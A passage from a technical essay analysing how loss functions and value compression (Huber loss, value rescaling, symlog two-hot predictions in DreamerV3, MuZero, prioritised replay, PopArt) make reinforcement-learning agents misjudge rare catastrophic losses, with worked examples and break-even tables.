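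The equivalence holds for a fixed target. In DQN the target usually includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which changes during training. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) point out in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that the full update therefore doesn't minimise any known loss, and that where it settles is still an open question. The running example avoids this difficulty if nothing of value follows the gamble, because the target is then just the reward and the answer can be derived in two lines of algebra.

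### How often, but not how bad

Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 and the agent's current estimate of the risky action is *q*. Learning settles where the upward pull from the escapes balances the downward pull from the catastrophes. With squared loss, each outcome pulls in proportion to its error:

0.999 × (0 − *q*) + 0.001 × (−1,000 − *q*) = 0, so *q* = −1.

With the Huber loss, the escapes pull as before, because their errors are small. The catastrophe's error is far beyond the threshold, so it pulls with a force of exactly 1:

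0.999 × (0 − *q*) + 0.001 × (−1) = 0, so *q* = −0.001/0.999, or about −0.001.

For any probability *p* below one half, the agent learns an estimate of −*p*/(1 − *p*), which depends on how often the catastrophe happens but not on how bad it is. A catastrophe of −1,000,000 would therefore give the same estimate as one of −1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected return if it costs 1,000 | Learned value if it costs 1,000 | Learned value if it costs 1,000,000 |
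|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | −100 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.4 | −400 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | −600 | −999.3 | −999,999.3 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |

With reward clipping and squared loss, the agent would value the one-in-a-thousand risk at −0.001. With the original rewards and the Huber loss, it would value the risk at −0.001001, so turning off reward clipping while keeping the Huber loss barely changes how the agent values a rare catastrophe.

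Clipping prediction errors does help with common catastrophes. The break-even probability falls from 1 to 0.5, because the estimate jumps from about −1 to about −999 when the catastrophe becomes more likely than not. It jumps because the linear part of the Huber loss behaves like the absolute error, which is smallest when the prediction is the median outcome instead of the mean. This gamble's median is 0 when the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5 and −1,000 when it is above. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) warns that choosing the action with the best median is typically suboptimal.

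A larger threshold reduces the bias. With a threshold of τ, the learned value is −τ*p*/(1 − *p*), as long as the catastrophe's error exceeds τ. For the one-in-a-thousand risk, a threshold of 100 would give −0.1, and reaching the correct −1 requires a threshold of 999. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on the choice, because every error then falls in the quadratic range. Both methods require the designer to know the size of the worst accident beforehand.

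### The loss in Ape-X DQfD and R2D2

Ape-X DQfD applies the Huber loss, with a threshold of 1, to targets that the function h has already compressed. The break-even probability of 0.0104 calculated earlier for value rescaling is based on the network learning the average of its targets, which squared loss ensures but the Huber loss doesn't.

With both rescaling and the Huber loss, the network's output for the risky action is again −*p*/(1 − *p*), now in compressed units. A setback has a compressed value of −0.424, so the agent is indifferent when *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.424, which gives *p* = 0.30. This threshold is about 29 times the one for rescaling alone and 300 times the correct one. It is lower than the 0.5 that the Huber loss produces without rescaling, because one unit of compressed error covers more than one unit of reward.

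The rescaled agent also stops distinguishing between large losses when they happen by chance. At the break-even point, any loss above about 5 falls in the linear part of the loss function, so the agent accepts the same 30% risk of losing 5, 1,000 or a million. For a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, the learned value after undoing h is −0.002, compared with −0.08 for rescaling under squared loss.

R2D2 seems to be less affected, because it builds on Ape-X, which Horgan and colleagues trained with squared error. With that loss, R2D2's break-even probability stays at 0.0131. But the software library RLlib has a version of R2D2 whose file *r2d2 tf policy* uses the Huber loss. Combined with R2D2's h, this would raise the break-even probability to 0.29.

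Squared loss doesn't guarantee that a catastrophe counts in full, either. Horgan and colleagues also limited the gradient, which is the combined correction to all the network's weights, to a size of 40. If an agent kept its estimates in a table and learned from one experience at a time, this limit would act like a Huber threshold of 40. Ape-X learns from 512 experiences at once. If it averages their gradients, a single error of 1,000 in such a table adds only about 2 to the gradient, so the limit doesn't affect it. In a deep network the gradient can be much larger, so how often the limit applies depends on the network.

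### What bounded errors are good for

Errors are clipped so that one huge error doesn't spoil the network's predictions for other states. If an action always leads to the same catastrophe, the agent still learns the right value, because no other outcomes pull the estimate back up and it keeps falling until it reaches −1,000. With a step size of 0.1, this takes the roughly 10,000 updates calculated earlier. With h, the target is only −40.6, and about 400 updates are enough. Error clipping therefore passes the tests for single outcomes and for sums over time if the environment is deterministic and training lasts long enough.

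Patterson and colleagues add that the agent often doesn't need the exact value. They describe a small grid in which the agent walks along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off gives −1,000 and returns the agent to the start. To solve the task, the agent only has to learn that stepping off is worse than walking on. Squared loss makes the network use much of its limited capacity to get the −1,000 right, which can make it rank the ordinary steps wrongly. In the running example with *p* = 1, an estimate that falls by 0.1 per update drops below the setback's −1 after eleven updates, long before it is accurate.

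This argument works well for cliffs that are always fatal. When the fall is uncertain, the agent has to multiply the size of the penalty by its probability, so it isn't enough to estimate that a fall is worse than a step. At *p* = 0.1, the risky action is on average a hundred times worse than the setback, but the clipped agent still prefers it.

Atari scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes DQN's Atari games as in some ways a best-case scenario, partly because they are deterministic. Clipping errors is also less certain to help than its popularity suggests. Patterson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which it did not consistently improve stability across a wider range of tasks.

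### Does prioritised replay repair the damage?

Prioritised replay revisits experiences with large prediction errors more often, so a catastrophe could produce more frequent updates, which could make up for each update being too small.

Sampling experiences in proportion to the size of their errors can almost entirely undo the effect of clipping. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves that absolute error with this sampling moves the network in the same average direction as squared error with uniform sampling. The Huber loss behaves like absolute error beyond its threshold. Suppose the agent values the risky action at −1, so that an escape has an error of 1 and a catastrophe an error of −999. Both errors produce gradients of size 1, but the agent replays each stored catastrophe 999 times as often as each stored escape. The break-even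 probability therefore returns to 0.001.

Practical agents use a milder version. Ape-X, the agent of Horgan and colleagues, samples each experience in proportion to its error raised to the power 0.6, which reduces the factor of 999 to 63. It then applies importance weights, which shrink the updates from experiences that it replays too often. Full weights would cancel the extra replay and restore each outcome's true frequency. That would give the correct average with squared loss, but it would bring back the bias with the Huber loss. Ape-X's weights have an exponent of 0.4, so they cancel only part of the extra replay, and the factor falls from 63 to 12.

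The table gives the resulting break-even probabilities for an agent with the Huber loss. It assumes that the priorities are always up to date.

| Replay | Original rewards | Rescaled as in Ape-X DQfD |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or prioritised with full importance weights | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Ape-X's exponents, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Exponent 0.6, no importance weights | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Fully proportional, no importance weights | 0.001 | 0.0045 |

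Prioritised replay with ordinary settings thus removes much of the distortion but still leaves the agent accepting more than 70 times the correct risk. Stronger prioritisation can make training unstable. Horgan and colleagues tried different prioritisation exponents on robot control tasks, where they also used squared error, and training sometimes diverged when the exponent was above 0.7. This is unsurprising, because replaying large errors often brings back the large total corrections that clipping was meant to prevent.

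Whether the same replay helps or hurts depends on the loss. It distorts an agent with squared loss in the opposite direction. With Ape-X's exponents and the original rewards, that agent's break-even probability would be about 0.00008, making it twelve times too cautious.

Replay also can't help with an accident that isn't in memory. Ape-X keeps about two million experiences in its Atari runs and discards the oldest first, however surprising they were. If a catastrophe happens once in ten million steps, the memory usually contains no example of it.

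### Clipping the average error

Patterson and colleagues propose a loss that limits large errors without changing what the agent learns about a gamble. DQN clips the error of each experience and then averages the results, whereas their loss averages the errors for a given state before applying the Huber function. In the running example with *p* = 0.001, the average error at an estimate of *q* is −1 − *q*. This is 0 only at *q* = −1, and clipping the average doesn't change where it is 0. If the agent has a separate estimate for every state, the squared, absolute and Huber versions of this loss all lead to the true expected return.

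The agent observes one outcome at a time, never the average. Patterson and colleagues therefore give the network a second set of outputs that learn to estimate the average error, and they clip those estimates. They keep these outputs from changing the shared layers, so that large errors in the estimates don't disturb the value estimates.

When the network can't represent every value exactly, different losses can lead to different compromises. Patterson and colleagues compared the Huber and squared losses on a prediction task that resembles the running example. The first state has a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000 and otherwise leads into a row of 49 harmless states. With only five features to describe all 50 states, the Huber loss gave slightly more accurate values than the squared loss. But they measured the error across all the states, and a loss can reduce that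 overall error while getting the first state's value wrong. An agent needs that value, about −10, to decide whether to enter the state.

They also proved that the squared and Huber versions have the same solution when the second estimator is exactly as limited as the first. Clipping then affects only the path towards that solution. In this respect it is much better than DQN's clipping, because it provides stability without permanently changing the agent's attitude to risk.

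QRC-Huber is an agent that learns to choose actions using clipped errors. Its updates are biased while the estimated average error is above the threshold, but the bias vanishes once the average error reaches 0, so it doesn't change the solution. A version based on absolute error has a larger bias, which often kept it from learning. QRC-Huber protects only partly against large errors, because it clips only a correction that involves the next state's value, while the current estimate still moves by the full error. If a catastrophe ends the episode, there is no next state, so the first −1,000 has its full effect on the estimate.

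QRC-Huber nevertheless learned reliably. Across 100 runs per task, it performed far better on average than DQN on four of five control tasks, even though Patterson and colleagues tried 120 combinations of settings for DQN and only 6 for QRC-Huber. The same agent with squared loss did poorly on the cliff task. On MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, QRC-Huber scored 0.53, the squared version 0.47 and DQN 0.36, but no reward in those games exceeds 1. None of these experiments requires the agent to weigh a small certain loss against a rare large one.

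### Classification losses

Another approach treats predicting a value as classification. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ayoub and colleagues study log-loss, which classifiers use to learn probabilities. They prove that with enough data, the prediction that minimizes log-loss is the mean, as with squared loss.

Applied to the running example, this maps −1,000 to 0 and 0 to 1. The setback becomes 0.999 and the risky action has a mean of 1 − *p*, so the break-even probability is 0.001, as it should be. If the network produces its prediction through the usual logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, each experience's pull on the function's input is the outcome minus the prediction, so its size still can't exceed 1. At a prediction of 0.999, the pull of a catastrophe has size 0.999 and that of an escape has size 0.001. This keeps their ratio intact, whereas the Huber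 loss shrinks the catastrophe's pull and leaves the escape's unchanged.

Dividing the rewards by 1,000 would also preserve the ratio, but it would make small differences hard to learn. The logistic function reduces this problem near the top of the range. Values of −1 and −10 become 0.999 and 0.99, which the function produces from inputs of 6.9 and 4.6, so a network can easily tell them apart. The designer still has to set the value of the worst possible outcome in advance.

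Ayoub and colleagues also criticise squared loss for giving too much weight to rare situations. In their example, a situation that arises once in *n* cases spoils the predictions for the common one, which they argue matters most for good decisions. That is reasonable when every reward lies between 0 and 1, because a mistake in the rare situation then lowers the average reward by at most 1/*n*. If the range is 1,000 units wide, the same mistake can lower it by 1,000/*n*, which may be more than the agent gains elsewhere. Log-loss could outperform squared loss in their experiment, which used a linear model to balance an inverted pendulum, but that is a single task without rare disasters.

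*XQC* (2025) extends the comparison to cross-entropy, which is log-loss for more than two categories. It proves that gradients with respect to the network's outputs can be arbitrarily large under squared error but are bounded under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore offers much of the stability of error clipping without a Huber threshold. DreamerV3 uses it to predict returns.

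## Symlog and two-hot predictions in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns to act mostly from imagined experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the agent, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) described a revised version. The agent has three parts that learn at the same time. The world model learns from replayed experience to predict what follows an action, including the reward and whether the episode continues. The critic estimates the return from each state. The actor chooses actions and learns from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to robot control and *Minecraft*, so it has to predict rewards and returns of any size without manual tuning.

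### A logarithm with an inverse

Hafner and colleagues compress numbers with

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

and undo the compression with

symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1).

DQfD applied the same logarithm to each reward. DreamerV3 adds up rewards on the original scale, as value rescaling does, and compresses only what its networks predict. In the simplest form of the method, a network outputs one number, and the loss is the squared difference between this output and the symlog of the target. The algorithm then applies symexp to the output to get the prediction.

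Symlog turns a setback of −1 into −0.69 and a catastrophe of −1,000 into −6.9, so the catastrophe is about ten times as large in the network's output. With R2D2's h, it was about 76 times as large. Symlog lacks the linear term that h uses to preserve the size of extreme losses, so a loss of a million becomes −13.8, twice the figure for a loss of a thousand.

A guaranteed loss of 1,000 still decodes to −1,000 if the network's output is exact, but small output errors matter more than they do with h. Near −1,000, an output error of 0.05 becomes an error of about 51 on the original scale, compared with 1.9 for Ape-X DQfD. Near a million, it becomes an error of about 51,000.

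Symlog has the same problem with gambles as h, but in a stronger form. A network trained with squared loss learns the average of its targets, which here are logarithms. For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.001, that average is 0.001 × (−6.9) = −0.0069, which symexp converts to a value of about −0.007 instead of the correct −1. An agent that chose actions by these values would be indifferent between the setback and the gamble at *p* = 0.69/6.9, or about 0.10, which is a hundred times the probability at which it should be indifferent.

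The severity of the accident has little effect on this figure. If the agent lost a million instead of a thousand in the catastrophe, the break-even probability would fall only from 0.10 to 0.05, while the correct probability would fall to one in a million. When the outcomes are gains, the agent is too cautious. Given a choice between a certain 999 and a gamble on 1,000 with a small risk of getting 0, it refuses any risk above 0.00014, about a seventh of what it should accept.

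### The same probabilities, two different values

Hafner and colleagues use plain squared error on symlog targets for inputs such as a robot's joint positions. Rewards and returns are noisier, so for these the network spreads its prediction over a grid of 255 possible values. The grid runs from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale in equal steps of about 0.157. On the original scale, the gaps between points grow with distance from zero. The two points nearest to −1 are −0.88 and −1.20, and the two nearest to −1,000 are −871.8 and −1,020.6.

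A target usally falls between two grid points. Two-hot encoding represents it by splitting all the weight between those two points, with more on the nearer one. In the *Nature* version, a target of −1,000 puts about 14% of the weight on −871.8 and 86% on −1,020.6, so that their weighted average is −1,000. The network learns to predict the weights by minimising cross-entropy, the classification loss discussed at the end of the previous section.

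With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is the average of all the encoded targets. For the one-in-a-thousand gamble, the network puts 0.999 on the grid point 0, about 0.00014 on −871.8 and about 0.00086 on −1,020.6. These weights contain both the probability of the catastrophe and its size. But the algorithm needs a single number, and there are two ways to get one:

- **Average the original values.** The grid points are on the original scale, and their weighted average is −1.
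- **Average the compressed values, then apply symexp.** The grid points are on the symlog scale, and their weighted average is −0.0069, which symexp turns into −0.007.

Almost identical network outputs therefore give values that differ by a factor of about 145. The first method has the correct break-even probability of 0.001. The second has 0.10, the same as squared error, because averaging logarithms discards severity even with the grid.

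MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019 that plans with a learned model, also averages compressed values. Its grid points are evenly spaced on the scale of h, with R2D2's ε of 0.001. MuZero takes their weighted average before applying h⁻¹, so its predictions have the same bias as R2D2's. The next table compares the methods' predictions under a perfect fit. A method that averages the original values gives the expected return in every row.

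| Chance of catastrophe | Expected return | Averaging symlog values | Averaging h values (MuZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.007 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | −10 | −0.07 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | −100 | −1.0 | −16 |
| 0.5 | −500 | −31 | −273 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

### DreamerV3 changed its method

In the January 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues average compressed values, defining the critic's value as the symexp of the average grid point. They use the same approach for the reward predictor. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, which adapts the code released at the time for another algorithm, reports that the code matched this description.

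The April 2024 revision of the preprint switched to averaging the original values, and the *Nature* paper does the same for both rewards and returns. Hafner and colleagues call this method the symexp two-hot loss. They say they use an exponentially spaced grid to keep gradients stable when returns vary by orders of magnitude. In the running example, the change lowers the break-even probability from 0.10 to 0.001.

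One sentence in the *Nature* paper says that the reward predictor learns through squared error on symlog targets, but several other passages say it uses the two-hot loss. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft, but a programmer who followed it would bring back the averaging of logarithms for rewards.

The *SymExpTwoHot* component of PyTorch's TorchRL library averages the original values, while fishyrl, a small independent library, by default averages the compressed values and then applies symexp, as the 2023 version did. TorchRL also offers squared error on symlog targets for both the reward predictor and the critic, according to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*.

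| Implementation | What it averages | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | symlog values | 0.10 |
| DreamerV3, April 2024 and *Nature* | original values | 0.001 |
| PyTorch, two-hot | original values | 0.001 |
| PyTorch, squared error | symlog values | 0.10 |
| fishyrl, default | symlog values | 0.10 |

All five could accurately be described as using "symlog predictions as in DreamerV3", so an engineer who relies on large penalties has to check the line of code that converts the network's output into a number. Even the official code is still changing, according to PyTorch, and its presets can differ from the published settings.

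The same question applies to newer agents. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) presents Simulus, an agent that predicts rewards and returns by classification, which significantly improved its results on Atari games, robot control and a survival game. This technique is usually called "regression as classification", a name that covers both ways of averaging. Disco103, the learning rule that Luo examined in 2026, still compresses its value targets with h.

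### Accidents within the imagined sequence

The break-even probability of 0.10 is for an agent that chooses actions using the biased values. DreamerV3's actor is often trained on better information, even in the 2023 version, because it learns from imagined sequences in which an accident either happens or doesn't.

Suppose the van could overtake on a bend. The world model predicts a probability for each possible next state and samples one. In most sequences the road is clear, and in a few the van hits an oncoming car. The reward predictor uses the sampled state as input. If that state shows a collision, the reward is always −1,000, so the predictor has no differing rewards to average and symexp recovers the full amount. With discrete actions, the actor's update averages returns over many sequences on the original scale. A collision with probability *p* therefore contributes −1,000*p*, and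 the break-even probability is 0.001.

The critic's bias matters more when the accident comes later. DreamerV3 calculates a λ-return, which blends the rewards in the imagined sequence with the critic's estimates at each step. With λ = 0.95, each further step before the accident shifts another 5% of the remaining weight to the critic. If the accident comes ten steps after the choice, the imagined outcome keeps 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the weight. The 2023 version's critic captures almost none of the other 40% of the penalty, so the break-even probability is about 0.0017. If the accident lies beyond the end of the sequence, only the critic's estimate can reflect it, and the agent accepts a risk of several per cent.

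Hidden causes are a problem at any distance. If the model's state doesn't show whether a chemical tank is about to fail, the reward predictor averages over both possibilities, and the 2023 version turns an expected loss of 1 into 0.007. MuZero has the same problem with every chance event, because its model predicts a single next state for each action. All the outcomes of the event then share one predicted reward and one predicted value, both averaged on the scale of h.

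The world model must also predict accidents at the right frequency, and two of DreamerV3's stabilising techniques can inflate that frequency. The first is free bits, which stops training the part of the model that predicts the next state on any step where its error is below 1 nat (a unit of surprise). Suppose everything in a task is predictable except the accident, and let *q* be the probability the model gives it. When an accident happens, the error is about −ln *q*, or 6.9 nats at *q* = 0.001, so training raises *q*. When there is no accident, the error is only about 0.001 nats, so training doesn't lower *q* again. By this calculation, *q* rises to about 0.37, where the error on an accident falls to 1 nat, and the actor learns in a simulated world with hundreds of times too many accidents. The bias disappears if other events keep the error above 1 nat on every step.

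The second technique mixes 1% of uniform randomness into the model's predictions. In the 2023 version, 32 variables describe each state and each variable has 32 possible values, so every value has a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. If one value of one variable could signal a catastrophe, the model's simulated steps would include it about three times in 10,000, even if the true chance were one in a million. The minimum probability is far lower if several variables have to change together.

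Both effects make the agent too cautious, whereas compressing losses makes it less cautious. They follow from the formulas rather than from measurements, and their size in a trained agent depends on how its model represents an accident.

### Gradients that ignore severity

Averaging the original values gives the right answer if the network has learned the right probabilities. With two-hot targets, the gradient at each of the network's outputs equals the predicted probability of a grid point minus its target weight, so its size never exceeds 1, whether the penalty for an accident is ten or a million. Hafner and colleagues want this because it keeps large returns from destabilising the network. Unlike the Huber loss, cross-entropy also preserves the relative frequencies of catastrophes and escapes. The size of the penalty enters later, when the algorithm multiplies each probability by the value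 of its grid point.

As a result, training doesn't push the network to be especially accurate about the outcomes that matter most. Suppose it gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001. This mistake changes the value of the gamble from −1 to −2 but raises the average loss by only about 0.0003 nats. Predicting 51.2% instead of 50% for a fair coin raises the loss by about the same amount. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0, the mistake about the coin changes the value by only 0.012, yet training puts about equal pressure on correcting both mistakes. If the catastrophe's reward were −1,000,000, the first mistake would change the value by 1,000, but the loss would still rise by about 0.0003 nats.

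Rare events also provide few examples. At *p* = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts include no catastrophe. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes around 100 catastrophes, or 100,000 attempts. Any method that estimates an expected return has this problem, including squared error on the original scale. Averaging logarithms hides the problem because the compressed estimate is steadier, partly because it hardly depends on the catastrophe. Doubling the probability only changes the value from −0.007 to −0.014.

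In the *Nature* version, the critic learns from both replayed experience, with a weight of 0.3, and imagined sequences, with a weight of 1. Real accidents can therefore affect its estimates even when the world model fails to predict them. DreamerV3 replays experience uniformly, which avoids the distortions of prioritised replay. Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay improved performance but left it out for simplicity. Simulus uses it, so its predictions may give surprising accidents too much weight unless something corrects for the extra replay.

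The far ends of the grid create a numerical problem. The outermost points are at about ±485 million on the original scale, so a stray probability of one in 485 million at one end changes the value by 1, as much as a setback does. Softmax, the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, never produces an exact zero. Stray probabilities at the two ends cancel if they are equal, but they may not be. If the algorithm averages compressed values instead, the same stray probability has almost no effect, because the outermost points are then only ±20.

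Rounding error can also distort the average over the grid. Hafner and colleagues set the last layer's weights to zero at the start of training, so all 255 grid points are equally likely and the average is 0. This average is the sum of a positive half of about 13 million and an equal negative half. Single-precision numbers of that size are 1 apart, so adding the terms in the wrong order can produce an error comparable to a setback. They recommend adding the positive and negative terms separately, each from small to large in magnitude, before combining them.

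### The worst value a grid can represent

A fixed grid also limits how low a training target can be. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.two_hot_encode* assigns any target outside the grid to the nearest end point, so the network receives the same target for every return below the grid's lowest point.

C51, a DeepMind agent from 2017, popularised predictions on a grid. Its Atari experiments used 51 equally spaced points from −10 to 10, which suited clipped rewards. C51 averages the original values, so it has no bias within this range. But if someone turned off reward clipping and kept the grid, a catastrophe of −1,000 would count as −10. This cap would make the break-even probability 0.1, about the same as for averaged logarithms.

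MuZero's grid, like Disco103's targets, runs from −300 to 300 on the scale of h, or about ±58,700 on the original scale. Most tasks cannot produce values as large as DreamerV3's limit of 485 million.

| Agent | Worst value on the original scale | Break-even probability for a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C51, with unclipped rewards | −10 | 0.1 |
| MuZero | −58,700 | 0.013 |
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | −485 million | 0.10 |
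| DreamerV3, *Nature* | −485 million | 0.001 |

A wide grid therefore does not guarantee that predictions preserve the severity of a loss. The 2023 version of DreamerV3 can represent far worse outcomes than MuZero can, but it understates a rare loss of 1,000 more than MuZero does.

A wide grid with equal steps on the original scale is also coarse. For Atari games without reward clipping, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested 255 points between −15,000 and 15,000, which are about 118 apart. On this grid, a guaranteed loss of 1 puts less than 1% of the weight on the point at −118 and the rest on 0. The network therefore has to predict probabilities to within a fraction of a per cent to distinguish that loss from no loss. The exponential grid avoids this because its points near zero are about 0.17 apart.

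### Dividing by the spread of returns

DreamerV3 handles scale differently for the actor. It calculates the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the returns in each batch of imagined experience, then smooths this range over time to get *S*. The actor's update divides every advantage by *S*, or by 1 if *S* is less than 1. The range excludes the top and bottom 5% of returns because a few unusual episodes would otherwise shrink all the other returns too much.

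A rare catastrophe falls within the ignored 5%. If one return in a thousand is −1,000 and the rest lie between −1 and 0, *S* is at most 1, so the actor divides by 1 and the catastrophe keeps an advantage of almost −1,000. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the first section's example, would have reduced it to about −31.6. If ordinary returns span a range of 100, percentile scaling turns the catastrophe into −10 and the setback of −1 into −0.01. Dividing by any constant leaves the ratio between them at 1,000.

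*S* jumps to about 1,000 when catastrophes make up more than 5% of the returns, which can happen early in training. The difference between a setback and no loss then shrinks to 0.001. The actor's entropy bonus, a small reward for choosing actions at random, doesn't shrink with it because the bonus has a fixed weight of 0.0003. For example, if a risky action has a 0.002 chance of catastrophe, it is worth −2. If the safe action is worth −1 and *S* is 1,000, the best compromise between return and randomness is to take the risky action about 3.4% of the time. Once the agent has learned to avoid most accidents, *S* falls and the bonus no longer affects this choice.

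DreamerV3 also adds risk when actions are discrete, because it mixes 1% uniform randomness into the actor's choices, as it does with the world model's predictions. With two actions, the agent takes each at least 0.5% of the time. If the risky action always caused a catastrophe, the randomness alone would reduce reward by an average of 5 per decision, five times the size of the setback, and no change to the penalty could prevent these catastrophes. A designer could switch off the randomness after training, but Hafner and colleagues evaluated the agent with it on.

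The optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the network's weights, can also reduce the effect of very rare accidents. The *Nature* version divides each gradient by a running root mean square of recent gradients, in which the newest has a weight of 1%. After the division, no gradient can be more than ten times the typical size. This limit hardly matters at *p* = 0.001. A batch starts from 1,024 states, and if each leads to the gamble, about one sequence per batch includes a catastrophe, so it is averaged with the ordinary outcomes before the division. At one in 100,000, only about one batch in a hundred includes a catastrophe, and its gradient counts for at most ten ordinary ones, whether the penalty is a thousand or a million.

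### What the experiments measured

Hafner and colleagues tested the 2023 version by changing one part at a time. Two-hot predictions improved performance significantly over squared error on symlog targets, and symlog did slightly better than R2D2's h on the same kind of grid. Both results favour the compression in general use. Two-hot learning helped most in tasks with sparse rewards. They attribute this to returns that cluster around two separate values. A rare catastrophe also produces such returns, although the sparse rewards in their tasks were for successes.

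For the *Nature* paper, Hafner and colleagues repeated such tests on 14 tasks. Two techniques for training the world model, one of them free bits, mattered most, followed by return scaling and the two-hot loss. Each technique was critical in some tasks and made little difference in others. They don't describe any comparison between averaging the original values and averaging the compressed ones, so the tests don't show how much the change after 2023 affected behaviour.

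The benchmarks mostly don't test whether the agent weighs a rare loss correctly. BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes five in which a constant multiplies all the rewards. The 2023 version of DreamerV3 averaged 0.77 on these, compared with 0.66 for Muesli, an earlier DeepMind agent. Multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a high score shows only that the agent can learn at different reward scales. In *Minecraft*, where DreamerV3 became the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones and loses 0.01 for each lost heart. Death ends the episode, so the main penalty for an accident is the loss of future milestones.

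The most extensive independent test is *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, which adds DreamerV3's techniques to PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a widely used algorithm that learns from real experience without a world model. The tests covered 57 Atari games with three runs each and 35 robot control tasks with five runs each, and took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors. When PPO uses two-hot predictions with symlog, it averages the compressed values, as the 2023 version of DreamerV3 does.

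On Atari games without reward clipping, symlog alone greatly improved PPO's scores, and all the techniques together recovered most of PPO's performance with clipping. Symlog made results slightly worse when rewards were clipped or already well scaled, as in the control tasks. This resembles Hessel and colleagues' results with PopArt, where most of the benefit also came from keeping numbers in a manageable range.

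Two-hot predictions did worse than the ordinary PPO critic in the control tasks and on Atari with clipped rewards. On Atari without clipping, they did about as well or better on most measures when added alone. The researchers still conclude that two-hot predictions harm PPO. Combining them with symlog also did worse than ordinary PPO on Atari, and removing them from the full set of techniques improved performance in the control tasks. That improvement conflicts with Hafner and colleagues' results, perhaps because the algorithms differ. DreamerV3 also predicts rewards this way, and its actor learns from those predictions, whereas PPO's actor receives the real rewards.

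In an experiment with the Atari game *Breakout*, researchers varied the range of PPO's two-hot grid. Performance dropped only slightly when they set the range to 1, far below the returns that a good player earns. PPO could evidently still learn from the real rewards, using the critic only as a rough baseline. An agent's score can therefore stay high even when its critic cannot represent the size of most outcomes, at least in a game without rare, enormous losses.

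## Rescaling that keeps expected values

Like compression, dividing every target by the same number keeps a network's targets small, but it also preserves the ranking of all gambles by expected value. The number is hard to choose before anyone knows how large the returns will be. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") to replace DQN's clipping. PopArt estimates the number during training.

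### A scale that moves with the targets

PopArt keeps a running mean of the targets, μ, and a running mean of their squares, ν. When a new target Y arrives, it updates both:

μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

The new scale is the standard deviation, σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²). The step size β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly these statistics follow recent targets. The network trains on the normalised target, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new. The algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ to get a value on the original scale.

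On its own, this would do damage. Changing μ and σ would change the predicted value of every state at once, including states that have nothing to do with the new target. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time. That layer multiplies the features φ from the layer below by weights W and adds a constant b, so the output is Wφ + b. The adjustment is

W_new = (σ/σ_new)W

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

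Substituting these shows that σ_new(W_newφ + b_new) + μ_new equals σ(Wφ + b) + μ, so every predicted value is unchanged. The network learns from the new target only after this step.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the agent correctly values the setback at −1 when the first catastrophe arrives. With β = 0.0001, μ moves to −0.1 and σ to about 10. The network's output for the setback changes from −1 to about −0.09, which still converts back to a value of −1. The normalised target for the catastrophe is −99.5 instead of −1,000.

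Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the absolute value of a normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 here. A first catastrophe of −1,000,000 would also have a normalised target of about −100. Unlike clipping, this preserves the difference in severity, because σ would now be about 10,000 instead of 10, and the algorithm uses σ to convert the output back.

The break-even probability doesn't change either. For any fixed μ and σ, the normalised values are:

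- safe action: (−1 − μ)/σ
- risky action: *p*(−1,000 − μ)/σ + (1 − *p*)(0 − μ)/σ = (−1,000*p* − μ)/σ

Both μ and σ cancel, so the two actions have equal expected value at *p* = 0.001. This rescaling is an affine transformation, the kind allowed by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Subtracting μ is safe even in tasks that end, because PopArt subtracts it from the whole target, not from each reward.

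PopArt slightly under-corrects the lower layers after a catastrophe. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that PopArt is equivalent to ordinary training in which the corrections to the lower layers are divided by σ². PopArt updates σ before it learns from a target, so a catastrophe raises σ² and shrinks its own correction. If all targets come from the gamble with *p* = 0.001, and β = 0.0001, each catastrophe raises σ² by about a tenth, and the lower layers respond to it about 9% less than they should. The last layer still receives the full correction. A larger β makes the shortfall in the lower layers larger.

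### One huge target in every thousand

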